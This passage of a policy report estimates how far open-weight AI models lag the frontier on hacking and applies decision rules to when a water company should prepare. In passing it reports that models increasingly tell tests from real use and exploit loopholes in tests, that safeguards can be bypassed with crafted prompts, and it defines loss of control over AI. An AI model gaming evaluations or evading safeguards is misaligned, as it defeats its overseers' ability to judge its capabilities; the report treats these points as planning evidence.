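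Some argue that attackers have the advantage in both biology and attacks on infrastructure. A defender has to fix every flaw, because an attacker needs only one. A cure for a new pathogen takes longer to develop than the pathogen takes to spread. If they are right, a few more months to adapt will not remove that advantage, and keeping the capability away from attackers is worth a great deal of effort.

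Toner accepts that states can restrict access for a while, but she objects to doing so indefinitely because the restrictions would become more invasive as they became less effective. Export controls can limit who builds the huge clusters that frontier models require, but they can't stop someone from running eight processors in a basement.

The two sides are closer than Toner's post suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues call nonproliferation "not a permanent solution" in the April 2025 version of their paper, and say that it gives policymakers time to make society more resilient. Toner also wants delay, followed by rapid adaptation. They still disagree about how long restrictions can last and how much surveillance is acceptable to make them last longer.

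### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Epoch AI compares models' general capability using its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of about four months, or 8 points.

The delay of any one model is much less certain. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, with an interval from 148 to 159. GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-5.5, which came out three days after Kimi K2.6, scored 158. Kimi's interval alone is consistent with a delay of anywhere from almost nothing to more than eight months. Some of the error probably affects all models alike and would cancel out in a comparison, but a planner should still prefer the average.

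The water company needs to know the delay specifically for hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this delay with two kinds of test in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The first kind consists of 70 separate tasks. The easiest 18 suit people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest 8 require about ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

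In the other test, called The Last Ones, a model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was a little under seven months older. V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking ability even at release. The estimate of 4 to 7 months therefore applies to the best open-weight model, and others may be further behind.

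Open-weight models from January to September 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind in AISI's internal tests, so the delay seems to have shrunk. AISI warns against extending its results to other capabilities, so a health ministry can't use them for biology. AISI also doesn't think the results show whether open-weight models will soon match the large advances that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The true delay may be slightly shorter than AISI measured, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models.

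UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and its US counterpart, covers the next leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best US models. In 41 exercises on turning flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so in 20 of them on average.

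But Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of its ten attempts, so the delay depends on how reliable the attack needs to be. A gang that needs it to work most of the time will have to wait for a better open-weight model. If the gang can retry, ten attempts give it about a 65% chance of at least one success, assuming the true success rate is 10% and the attempts are independent. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also had no defenders, so a real company that monitors its systems should be harder to attack.

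Later measurements do not show the delay steadily shrinking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compares models on Epoch AI's separate index of hacking ability and puts Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 at 6 to 7 months behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts how many days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December 2026, he put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

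| Open-weight model | Test | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models, January to September 2025 | hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Leading models since January 2026, average | general index | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | separate hacking tasks | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | separate hacking tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | simulated network attack | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
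| Kimi K3.1 Pro | comparison of frontier scores | 3 months |
| Amazon Ergo | comparison of frontier scores | nearly 6 months |

For the water company, 4 to 7 months is a reasonable range, and the simulated network attack is the closest match to the danger it faces. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which relays a report by WIRED, the evaluation company Vals tested models in two simulated company networks. An open-weight DeepSeek model achieved 73% of its goals, and a restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81%. This suggests that the difference between open-weight and restricted models may be small in some settings, but converting it into months would require knowing how fast scores on this test have been rising.

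The release date of an open-weight model also only approximates when gangs will have the capability. Some will need longer to set up the model, build a scaffold and learn to use both. Others may have the capability before the release, because, as Bernardi and colleagues note, users can sometimes get round a closed model's safeguards with cleverly written prompts, and thieves may steal its parameters. Meta's Llama appeared online a week after the company began giving it to researchers on request. A planner who expects attackers to succeed in this way should set the delay to zero.

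These measurements support Toner's doubts about chip controls. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on the simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models. At those prices, attackers would hardly need a data centre. The measurements also support Hendrycks and colleagues' concern about open release, because the delay ends when a developer publishes a model's parameters, which nobody can then withdraw. Several of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so Western governments could not lengthen the delay much without China's agreement.

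### How long protection takes

Preparation time includes steps that engineers may leave out of their estimates, such as approving the money and hiring a contractor. If the water company needs six months for those steps before it can start a year of work on its pumping controls, it should use 18 months in the calculation.

A whole sector may take much longer to prepare than one company. If 300 water companies each need a specialist contractor for a year, and the available contractors can serve 100 at a time, the sector will need at least three years. A regulator who allowed only the year that one company needs would start at least two years too late.

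The obstacles differ from measure to measure:

- **Repairing industrial software.** Hendrycks and colleagues write that known flaws in essential systems sometimes remain for years or decades. Some systems can't stop for maintenance, some depend on old software to work with other equipment, and sometimes the supplier no longer exists. They give no data on how common such long waits are.
- **Passing and applying a law.** Sarma and colleagues speak of "years" for new benefits and retraining, without a more exact figure. The vote is only part of that time, because an agency then has to write rules and recruit staff.
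- **Screening orders for DNA.** Companies that make DNA to order can check customers and refuse requests for known pathogens. One company can start by itself, but a would-be attacker will look for a supplier that doesn't check. Preparation is complete only when the last suitable supplier has joined.
- **Building vaccine capacity.** Governments can build factories before an outbreak, but the final vaccine may have to wait until scientists know the pathogen. Toner also recommends research on vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens. Nobody can promise a completion date for such research, so a planner should not rely on it to meet a deadline.

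"Years" is too vague an estimate of preparation time for this calculation, so planners should look at how long similar projects took in their own organisation or country. They can also start with how much time is left. If a capability reaches the frontier today and open-weight models follow in 4 to 7 months, a two-year measure started today will be ready 17 to 20 months after those models arrive, and a four-year measure more than three years after. Both measures had to start before the capability appeared, and a better estimate of the preparation time would not change that.

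### Assessing a society's capacity to respond

A government also has to know how well the country could cope if protection came late. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring this with indicators in three categories. Vulnerability covers conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity is what a society can use immediately after a shock, such as incident response teams and stocks of medicine. Adaptive capacity is longer-term policies and investments, such as training security specialists or setting standards for essential services.

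Some of the proposed indicators relate directly to preparation time. The speed at which organisations install security updates indicates how long a newly discovered flaw is likely to remain open. The number of security specialists limits how many companies can work on their defences at once. Gandhi and colleagues suggest estimating that number from the number of users of GitHub, a website for sharing code, but this would be a crude measure because most programmers are not security specialists.

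A trial of the framework on Australia, using public data, suggested that the country could improve its medical stockpiles and supply chains, its screening of orders for dangerous biological and chemical materials, and its government's own cyber security. The trial did not produce an overall score, and without a standard for adequate resilience or results from other countries, it could not establish whether Australia's capacity was sufficient. Detailed public data were available for health emergencies, but no cyber security index with useful detail was found.

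The framework describes a society at one moment, but a planner needs to know how fast it can change. Repeating the assessment would help. If the share of water companies with separated controls rose from 40% to 55% in a year, the remaining 45% would take another three years at the same pace. The last companies might take longer, since they tend to have the oldest equipment and smallest budgets.

### A worked example with an eight-month error

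In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast that the best agents would reach 90% on Cybench in December 2026. Suppose the water company had chosen that score as its cause for concern. With a delay of 4 to 7 months, it would have needed protection to be in place by some point between April and July 2027. Since preparation takes 18 months, it would have had to start between October 2025 and January 2026 at the latest.

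An error in the frontier date shifts both of the other dates by the same amount:

| Capability reaches the frontier | Protection needed | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026, eight months early | August to November 2026 | February to May 2025 |
| December 2026, as forecast | April to July 2027 | October 2025 to January 2026 |
| August 2027, eight months late | December 2027 to March 2028 | June to September 2026 |

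If the company started in October 2025, it would finish in April 2027. If the early date was right, gangs would have had the capability for 5 to 8 months by then. They would have got it even before the month when the company expected it at the frontier, because the error is larger than the whole delay. If the late date was right, the protection would be ready 8 to 11 months before anyone tested it, and the company would have spent the money sooner than necessary.

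The early date was close, since agents reached 90% on Cybench by April 2026 at the latest and probably in February. When the forecast was published, the company appeared to have 26 to 29 months of lead time, which left 8 to 11 months to decide. If the capability arrived in April 2026, the lead time was only 18 to 21 months. A company could still have finished in time if the delay was seven months and it decided within three months of reading the forecast, but not if it waited for its next annual budget.

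A change in the delay matters less here. With the 6 to 10 months AISI found for 2025 models, the latest start would have been between December 2025 and April 2026. The newer estimate moves it two to three months earlier, but AISI published that estimate in mid-2026, after both sets of dates had passed. The frontier date is far less certain. Pimpale and colleagues' 95% interval for it was three years long, and the date the company should prepare for within such a range depends on what it would lose by being late or early.

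A company that discovers it is late can still shorten its exposure by dividing the work into stages. It could disconnect remote access to the pumps within weeks and send staff to the sites until the new network is ready. It would pay more in wages and repairs would be slower, but only for the five to eight months in which it would otherwise be unprotected.

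## Weighing the cost of preparing too early against too late

To choose a date within the three-year range of the Cybench forecast, the water company has to compare the costs of being ready too early and too late. Meteorologists have studied a simpler version of this problem since the 1920s, in which people must decide whether to protect themselves against weather that may not come.

### Whether to protect at all

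A road authority can grit its roads tonight at a cost C. If it does not and ice forms, it suffers a loss L. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, compares the two choices for a given probability of ice, p. Gritting always costs C, and doing nothing costs pL on average, so gritting is cheaper whenever

p > C / L

Richardson, of the European weather centre ECMWF, collects estimates of this cost–loss ratio from earlier studies. The ratio is about 0.125 for gritting roads in winter and between 0.02 and 0.05 for orchard growers. A grower with a ratio of 0.05 should take precautions at a 6% chance of damaging weather, even though most of those precautions will turn out to be unnecessary.

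For the water company, L is the loss that the protection would prevent. Suppose separated pumping controls cost $240,000 a year in interest, upkeep and slower repairs, and an outage would cost $20 million, so the ratio of cost to loss is 1.2%. If the company expects one water company in ten to suffer an outage each year once gangs have the capability, the protection is worth buying once the chance that gangs have it exceeds 12%. If it expects only one in a hundred to suffer an outage, the protection would not be worth the expense even if gangs certainly had the capability. AI forecasts don't estimate that attack rate, which has to come from sources such as insurers' claims.

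Richardson's rainfall data also show why forecasters should publish probabilities. Yes-or-no forecasts of rain five days ahead helped only users with cost-loss ratios between about 0.2 and 0.6. Probability forecasts helped a much wider range of users, because each user could choose how likely rain had to be before acting. Likewise, a forecaster who publishes only "December 2026" for an AI capability leaves out the chances that it arrives earlier or later, which a cautious hospital or a relaxed office manager would need to decide when to prepare.

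### The best date to be ready

Once the company has decided to protect itself, it needs a completion date. Let a be the monthly cost of having the protection ready before gangs have the capability, and let b be the monthly cost of gangs having the capability before the protection is ready. Let F be the probability that gangs have the capability by the completion date.

Now suppose the company postpones completion by a month. If the capability has not arrived, which has probability 1 − F, the company saves a. If it has arrived, the company loses b. Postponing pays as long as a(1 − F) is greater than bF, so the best date is the one at which

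F = a / (a + b)

A newspaper seller deciding how many copies to stock faces the same calculation. Stocking too many leaves unsold copies, like months when protections sit idle, and stocking too few loses sales, like months without protection.

Each idle month costs the water company $20,000. If gangs with the capability have a 0.9% chance per month of causing the $20 million outage, an unprotected month costs $180,000 on average. The company should then aim for the date when the probability that the capability has arrived reaches 10%, which is $20,000 divided by the sum of the two monthly costs.

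To find that date, it needs a full probability curve. The 2025 forecast for 90% on Cybench, whose method an earlier section describes, gives only a best guess of December 2026 and an interval from April 2026 to April 2029. The best guess can serve as the median, although Pimpale and colleagues caution that the two need not be exactly equal. Measured from February 2025, the three dates are 14, 22 and 50 months away. A lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, suits a forecast with a longer late side, but one such curve cannot pass through all three points. The planner can fit each side separately:

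early side: s = ln(22/14) / 1.96 = 0.231

late side: s = ln(50/22) / 1.96 = 0.419

target wait = 22 × exp(z × s) months

Here z is the point on the standard bell curve with the target probability to its left. For a target of 10%, z is −1.28, which gives a wait of 16.4 months.

| Cost of an unprotected month compared with an idle one | Target probability | Frontier date to plan for | Latest start for the water company |
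|---|---|---|---|
| nine times as high | 10% | about July 2026 | May to August 2025 |
| three times as high | 25% | September 2026 | July to October 2025 |
| equal | 50% | December 2026 | October 2025 to January 2026 |
| one third as high | 75% | July 2027 | May to August 2026 |

The last column adds the delay of 4 to 7 months before gangs catch up with the frontier and subtracts 18 months for preparation. The dates look more exact than they are because this calculation treats the delay as known.

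For a company with nine-to-one costs, planning for the best guess, December 2026, would cost about twice as much as planning for July. On this curve, planning for December would leave the company unprotected for 1.8 months and idle for 4.9 months on average, at a total cost of about $416,000. Planning for July would leave it unprotected for 0.2 months and idle for 8.9, at a cost of about $208,000. But the nine-to-one ratio is uncertain. If the monthly chance of an outage were 0.1% instead of 0.9%, an unprotected month would cost the same as an idle one, and December would be the right target.

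### When the forecast itself is late

Agents reached 90% on Cybench by April 2026, and probably in February, so even the cautious target of July was about three to five months late. Using this curve, the company would have planned for April only if an unprotected month cost 39 times as much as an idle one, and for February only if it cost over 200 times as much.

The rule adjusts for the planner's costs but cannot correct a biased forecast. If every date in a forecast is five months too late, every target derived from it is also five months too late, whatever the costs. A planner has to correct the forecast first, for instance by widening its range with the halve-and-double rule of thumb from the check of earlier forecasts. That would move the early end of the interval to January 2026 and the 10% date to April 2026. The April date is a more useful target, but it is not independent evidence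 for the rule of thumb, which is based partly on the Cybench case.

### Where the timing rule breaks down

Richardson shows that the cost–loss threshold is best only if the probabilities are well calibrated. The timing rule also depends on good calibration. Weather services can correct their daily forecasts against the results, but forecasters of AI agents have only a few results to learn from.

This harms cautious planners most, because they rely on the early end of the curve, where there is the least evidence. Weather services estimate probabilities by running many simulations with slightly different starting conditions. In Richardson's idealised example of a rare event, increasing the number of simulations from 10 to 50 helped users in general, but going beyond 50 mainly helped those with low cost–loss ratios. More bootstrap samples would not make the early end of the Cybench forecast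 more trustworthy, because they would all come from the same few models.

The rule also minimises average cost, which is a poor guide when a single loss could be fatal. Suppose the water company has $25 million in reserves, and losing half of whatever it has left would always hurt it equally. Economists represent this with a logarithmic scale of value. A $20 million outage would leave the company with $5 million, and its threshold for protection would fall from 1.2% to

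ln(25/24.76) / ln(25/5) = 0.6%

Nobody can give a credible value for the loss L from human extinction or a permanent loss of freedom. If a planner sets L to infinity, the rule justifies any protection against any possible threat, so it no longer helps the planner choose between them. Early action can be irreversible too, because a law that creates a licensing system also creates companies and officials with an interest in keeping it.

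The costs may also fall on different people. Suppose an unprotected month costs $180,000, of which the company bears $60,000 and its customers bear the rest. The company's own ratio of late to early costs would be three to one, so it would plan for September 2026, although July would be better for the town as a whole. A regulator can close that gap by setting an earlier deadline or paying a subsidy.

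Finally, the rule sets one date today, although the company may learn more before it has to commit. Suppose it can start building now or in three months, and there is a 25% chance that gangs will get the capability early. If they do, starting now is just in time, while waiting leaves the company unprotected for three months, at a cost of $540,000. If they get it late, starting now means twelve idle months, at a cost of $240,000.

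| Choice | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Start now | $180,000 |
| Wait three months and learn nothing | $270,000 |
| Wait three months and learn which case is true | $135,000 |

In this example, waiting is worthwhile only if the company learns something in the meantime. With perfect information in three months, it should wait unless the chance of early arrival is above about 31%. Real test results will seldom settle the question, so waiting is usually worth less than the last row suggests. The company can also use the time to get budget approval and hire a contractor. These steps take six of its 18 months and cost little, so it can complete them before it decides whether to build.

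### Choosing without trusted probabilities

Planners who do not trust any one probability curve can use robust decision-making instead. They list several plausible futures, work out how each option would do in each future, and look for an option that does acceptably in all of them. In full versions of the method, analysts simulate hundreds or thousands of futures and look for the conditions under which each option fails.

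In a small example, the water company makes its decision in February 2025, and gangs are six months behind the frontier. Under the staged option, the company spends $50,000 on approvals and design immediately, then starts the year of building when a frontier agent reaches 90%. Gangs would reach that level six months before the building is finished, so the company disconnects remote access to the pumps for those six months, which costs $60,000 a month.

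| Option | Frontier in April 2026 | Frontier in December 2026 | Frontier in April 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start all the work at once | $40,000 | $200,000 | $760,000 |
| Finish on the date implied by the best guess | $1,440,000 | $0 | $560,000 |
| Do nothing until a frontier agent reaches 90% | $2,160,000 | $2,160,000 | $2,160,000 |
| Staged work | $410,000 | $410,000 | $410,000 |

The figures leave out the cost of construction, which is the same for all four options. A company that wants the lowest worst-case cost should choose staged work, which never costs more than $410,000. Another common method is to minimise regret, the difference between what an option costs and what the best option would have cost in the same future. By that standard, starting at once is slightly better, because its largest regret is $350,000, compared with $410,000 for staged work. A company using either method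 would reject a plan built around the best guess, which would have been very expensive in a future close to the one that happened.

Planners using these methods must still judge which futures to include, because leaving one out in effect gives it a probability of zero. If the planner adds a future in which gangs never get the capability, starting at once would waste the whole cost of construction in that future, while the staged plan would waste only $50,000. Staged work is then the better choice by either method.

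In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) proposes rules that governments could keep using whether AI progress slows, continues at its current pace or accelerates. He draws on scenarios from the OECD, which gave them no probabilities because the evidence could not rule any of them out. He wants officials to classify each use of AI partly by how easily they could reverse a mistake, and to review their rules every three or six months. He synthesised the framework from other work and has not tested whether agencies that follow it do better.

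Sarma and colleagues separate investments that are useful on any timeline from those that make sense only on some. The first group includes technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, the tracking of trends and forums for international coordination. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if powerful AI is close, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if it is further off. They admit that even the generally useful investments may not produce results in time if the shortest forecasts are right.

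The no-regret measures from the start of the report, such as offline backups, are the extreme case. Many other measures recover part of their cost by also stopping ordinary criminals. If B is the benefit against ordinary threats, the cost–loss rule becomes

p > (C − B) / L

If separated controls prevent $140,000 of ordinary losses a year, the net cost falls from $240,000 to $100,000 and the threshold from 1.2% to 0.5%. When the ordinary losses prevented (B) are at least as large as the cost (C), the measure is worthwhile at any probability. "No regret" only means that a measure is better than doing nothing, so a hospital that spends its whole security budget on backups may still regret not spending some of it on something more useful.

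### The asymmetry argument

Many people argue that governments should plan for capable AI agents to arrive early, because being unprepared would be worse than being prepared too soon. Sarma and colleagues set out the case for and against this view.

If AI transforms the economy in the early 2030s and governments are not ready, companies might deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards, systems might fail where lives depend on them, and legislators might improvise rules in a crisis. An unprepared country could also fall behind rivals with better plans. If a country prepares for the early 2030s and the change comes in 2050 instead, it will have paid early for skilled staff, testing and monitoring, but it could have used them all in the meantime.

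Critics answer that this list of drawbacks is too short. Money spent on a speculative danger is not available for present problems. Badly designed rules can favour large companies, which can afford the paperwork, over new ones. They can also hinder open-source developers and people who use AI for defence, and nobody can count the research projects that never start. Politicians easily overlook these drawbacks because they are spread thinly and appear late, whereas voters notice a disaster and know whom to blame. The argument for preparing early can also justify almost any amount of spending if the possible disaster is terrible enough.

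People who disagree about the timing rule often have different policies in mind. Building a testing team five years early costs a government little, since it pays some salaries and gains experience. Five years of an unnecessary licensing system could cost far more. The argument that preparing too early does less harm than preparing too late is therefore convincing for testing but much less so for restrictions, even if both address the same danger. Sarma and colleagues recommend assuming the shorter plausible timelines for security policy, on the grounds that building model-testing capacity too early costs little.

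An early measure can also be the wrong one. The timing rule leaves out this part of Bengio and colleagues' "evidence dilemma", since a is only the cost of having the right protection too soon. If the company thinks there is a 30% chance that it will have to replace an early design costing $1 million, it should add $300,000 to the expected cost of starting early. This added cost is a reason to prefer designs that are easy to change.

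Evidence may also come too late, and waiting may not make it much firmer. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. Companies faced this problem when they introduced the biology safeguards of 2025. Xavier recommends acting on the best evidence available, stating openly what is uncertain, and revising the measure as results come in. That works for a filter on a model, which a company can relax quickly, but less well for a factory or a treaty.

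### What false alarms cost

If planners repeatedly prepare for dangers that do not come, people may stop listening to them. Tornado warnings in the United States offer some of the best evidence on this, because there are many of them and most are false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios. The false-alarm ratio is the share of warnings that no tornado follows. After adjusting for other recorded conditions, the paper estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in the ratio, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12 to 29% more expected deaths and 14 to 32% more expected injuries.

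The likely explanation is that people who have experienced many false alarms are slower to take shelter. But the study measured casualties, not how people responded to warnings, so an unrecorded difference between the areas could explain part of the result.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, studied how people respond to tornado warnings and found no such effect. In four surveys with 4,162 responses from the southeastern United States, neither a county's actual false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People's beliefs about the ratio were unrelated to the real one, and those who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. The surveys relied on people's own reports, which may differ from what they do during a warning. About 75% of US tornado warnings are false alarms, according to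 the paper, and the public has evidently not stopped responding to them altogether.

UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) interprets the wider evidence as showing that warnings become less effective over time for hazards with many false alarms. It adds that agencies can keep people's trust by being open about their warnings. If no attack happens, a government that told water companies it thought there was a one in four chance of one by next summer has less to explain than a government that said an attack was coming.

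People may also lose interest if a correct warning comes too early. Black and Ashley (2011) cite earlier work by Simmons and Sutter in which tornado warnings up to about 15 minutes ahead reduced casualties, while longer ones were associated with more deaths than no warning. One possible reason is that people decide the alarm was false when nothing happens soon. AI warnings concern months or years, so the 15-minute figure does not apply to them, but a water company's board could similarly lose patience with a two-year warning.

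False alarms take up people's time even if they don't erode trust. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year, worth $2.7 billion, under county-wide warnings between 1996 and 2004. Forecasters can reduce this time by warning only when they are more certain, but then they miss more storms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that US forecasters have raised their threshold for a warning in recent years, which cut false alarms but gave people less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that the reduction in false alarms had merit.

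Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, calculated how readily a forecaster should warn. They estimate that the villagers in Aesop's fable would lose about $60 of working time by running to the hillside and about $600 in sheep by staying at home when a wolf came. By the cost–loss rule, the boy should shout whenever the probability of a wolf is above 10%, even though most of his alarms would be false. But if false alarms make the villagers less likely to come, shouting less often may save more sheep.

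In their simplest model, every forecast probability between 0 and 1 is equally common, and the share of people who respond equals the warning threshold w. If forecasters warn only at 60% or more, 60% of people respond. When protection costs almost nothing compared with the loss, the benefit of the warnings is proportional to

w × (1 − w²)

Here w is the share of people who respond, and 1 − w² is proportional to the number of dangerous events that the warnings cover. The product w(1 − w²) is greatest at a threshold of w = 1/√3, or about 58%, although the ordinary rule would put the threshold near zero. At the time, the UK's Met Office used a 60% threshold for its early warnings of severe weather.

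This result depends heavily on how people respond to false alarms, which Roulston and Smith had to assume because, they say, it is poorly understood. If false alarms don't affect behaviour, as the surveys of Lim and colleagues suggest, the best threshold is again the cost–loss ratio. For rare events and users who are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold reduces costs by less than 5%, because near-certain forecasts are too uncommon to help much.

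The water company can ignore this problem when it decides for itself, because it does not have to persuade anyone else to respond, but a regulator who warns 300 companies cannot. Roulston and Smith advise forecasters to publish probabilities and let users decide, so that forecasters need not guess how much caution their audience will tolerate. This approach also suits AI forecasts, which take so long to come true or fail that nobody will know for years how many false alarms users will accept.

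### What late action cost English hospitals

In May 2017 the WannaCry attack locked computers around the world for ransom. The UK's National Audit Office found in *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017) that the attack disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. The NHS cancelled thousands of appointments as a result.

In 2014 the government had told the trusts to plan their move away from Windows XP, an old operating system. In March and April 2017 the health service's IT agency sent them critical alerts asking them to install an update that would have blocked the attack. The auditors found that all the infected organisations could have protected themselves with relatively simple measures. The health department had no formal way to check whether the trusts had followed its advice.

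The update was an easy decision under the cost–loss rule, because it cost little compared with the disruption and also protected against other attacks. A more accurate forecast would have made little difference to trusts that did not act on a specific alert. Lead time helps planners only if somebody is responsible for using it and somebody else checks that they do.

We can't infer from WannaCry how often late action leads to disaster, because official reviews usually follow visible failures, and auditors seldom investigate a hospital that bought protection it turned out not to need. The public record therefore contains more evidence of acting too late than of spending unnecessarily, which makes the asymmetry argument look stronger than it might if the record were complete.

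### Forecasts that change what they predict

Forecasts about AI can affect what happens, because AI developers, investors and attackers can respond to them. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which Gordon Moore called "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". It began as his observation of how fast computer chips were improving. The US semiconductor industry then used it as a baseline for its plans, and each manufacturer knew it would fall behind if it did not keep pace.

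Forecasts of rapid AI progress can speed that progress up by attracting money and talented people. They can also make regulation seem more urgent, which may slow progress down. Forecasts of slow progress may discourage investors or make governments complacent.

Suppose an earlier forecast date attracts more investment, so that a capability arrives after 16 months plus a quarter of the wait that the forecaster announces. If the forecaster announces 24 months, the capability arrives after 22. The only announcement that would come true is

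16 / (1 − 0.25) = 21.3 months

Nobody has measured such an effect for AI, and one forecast among many would probably have much less influence. The effect may be larger when a company that builds the models makes the forecast, because it can use the predicted date to raise money and then spend that money on meeting the date.

Sarma and colleagues see some benefit in this influence, since a shared timeline can help safety researchers, infrastructure builders and regulators coordinate. But if they all plan around the same date and it is too late, none of them will be ready in time. The water company's contractor may also be fully booked in the months just before a date that every other company has chosen, which is a reason to start earlier than the timing rule recommends.

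A forecast of harm is hard to check if it leads people to prevent the harm, as in the earlier example of the pumping controls. New defences do not affect agents' scores on Cybench, so a forecast of capability can still be checked. Planners should therefore ask forecasters to predict capability and harm separately, and to state what protection they assume when they predict harm.

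## Fixing in advance what will set off a response

The water company's staged plan saves money only if the company knows when to begin each stage. It can sort its measures by whether each one takes more or less time than the 4 to 7 months by which gangs lag behind the frontier.

- The company begins some measures now, either because they are no-regret measures or because they are slow and cheap, such as getting the budget approved and choosing a contractor.
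- A forecast has to start any measure that takes longer than the delay, such as the year of work on the separate network.
- An observed capability or effect can start the quick measures, such as disconnecting remote access to the pumps.

### What a trigger has to specify

A trigger is an observation, agreed in advance, that starts a planned response or review. The publication of a new forecast counts as an observation too. The company might write down two triggers:

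| | Start building the separate network | Disconnect remote access |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | forecast chance that gangs will have the capability within 12 months | success of open-weight models in a simulated attack on a company network |
| Threshold | 10% | one complete attack in ten attempts |
| Safety margin | use the earlier of two independent forecasts | also count a model that gets through 25 of the 32 steps |
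| Who measures | the regulator, every three months | a testing institute, within two weeks of each major release |
| Who must act, and by when | the chief engineer signs the contract within 30 days | the operations manager cuts the connection within two weeks |
| What would cancel it | a chance below 5% at two reviews in a row, before building starts | the new network is working |

The 10% comes from applying the timing rule to a company that loses nine times as much in a month without protection as in a month when the protection sits idle. Building takes 12 months once the approvals are in place, so the company should start when there is a 10% chance that gangs will have the capability by the time it finishes. Under the February 2025 forecast for Cybench, it would have started between November 2025 and February 2026. The open-weight model Kimi K3 has since completed the simulated attack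 in one of ten attempts, so a company that adopted this plan today would have to disconnect remote access and start building immediately.

A safety margin lowers the threshold to allow for late results and weak tests. Suppose the company is concerned about an agent that scores 90% on Cybench. If a tester runs the benchmark every three months and takes a month to report, the company may learn of that score four months late. Weak elicitation could hide about four more months of progress, which is roughly the gap between Pimpale and colleagues' low- and high-elicitation forecasts. At their low-elicitation rate of 0.117 log-odds a month, eight months of progress comes to 0.94. Subtracting that from 2.20, the log-odds of 90%, gives 1.26, which puts the threshold at a score of 78%.

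A trigger set at 78% would have fired in November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82%. Agents probably reached 90% the following February, so the margin would have given the company about three months instead of eight. Scores had jumped from 60% to 82% between two models released two months apart, and a single jump that large can use up most of a margin.

The company needs a threshold for stopping that is well below its threshold for starting. If it started at 10% and stopped at 9%, small revisions to the forecast could make it hire and dismiss its contractor several times. It also needs a named person who must act by a deadline, because an alert alone may achieve little, as English hospitals found in the WannaCry cyberattack.

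If no single indicator is good enough, a planner can combine two. Suppose each has an 80% chance of detecting a real capability and a 10% chance of a false alarm, and their errors are independent. Acting when either is positive catches 96% of real cases but raises the false-alarm rate to 19%. Acting only when both are positive lowers that rate to 1% but catches just 64% of real cases. The first rule suits cheap steps that the company can undo, and the second suits expensive ones. JRC, the European Commission's research service, proposes a "dual-trigger" system for AI models that combines tests of capability with benchmarks of safety, so that only some models would undergo the more rigorous and costly safety tests.

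People also have to agree on what event they are looking for. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, found no common definition of "loss of control" over AI. Some definitions require AI to be more intelligent than people, and some apply only if people could never regain control. This disagreement could lead governments to raise the alarm over minor events and miss early signs of serious ones. Stix and colleagues therefore separate three degrees. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. A government could plan in advance a response to each of the first two, but a response triggered by the third would come too late.

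### Flood aid that arrives before the flood

Humanitarian agencies already use triggers like these. In anticipatory action, donors and agencies agree beforehand on a forecast threshold, a plan and a sum of money. When the forecast passes the threshold, the fund pays out before the disaster happens.

By the summer of 2020, the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund and its partners had agreed on two triggers for responding to floods on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh. The agencies would get ready if a forecast about ten days ahead gave more than a 50% chance of a one-in-five-year flood, and they would act if a forecast about five days ahead put the river more than 0.85 metres above the official danger level. The forecasts met both triggers that July. The fund provided $5.2 million, and the World Food Programme sent 23,434 households about $53 each before the flood peaked.

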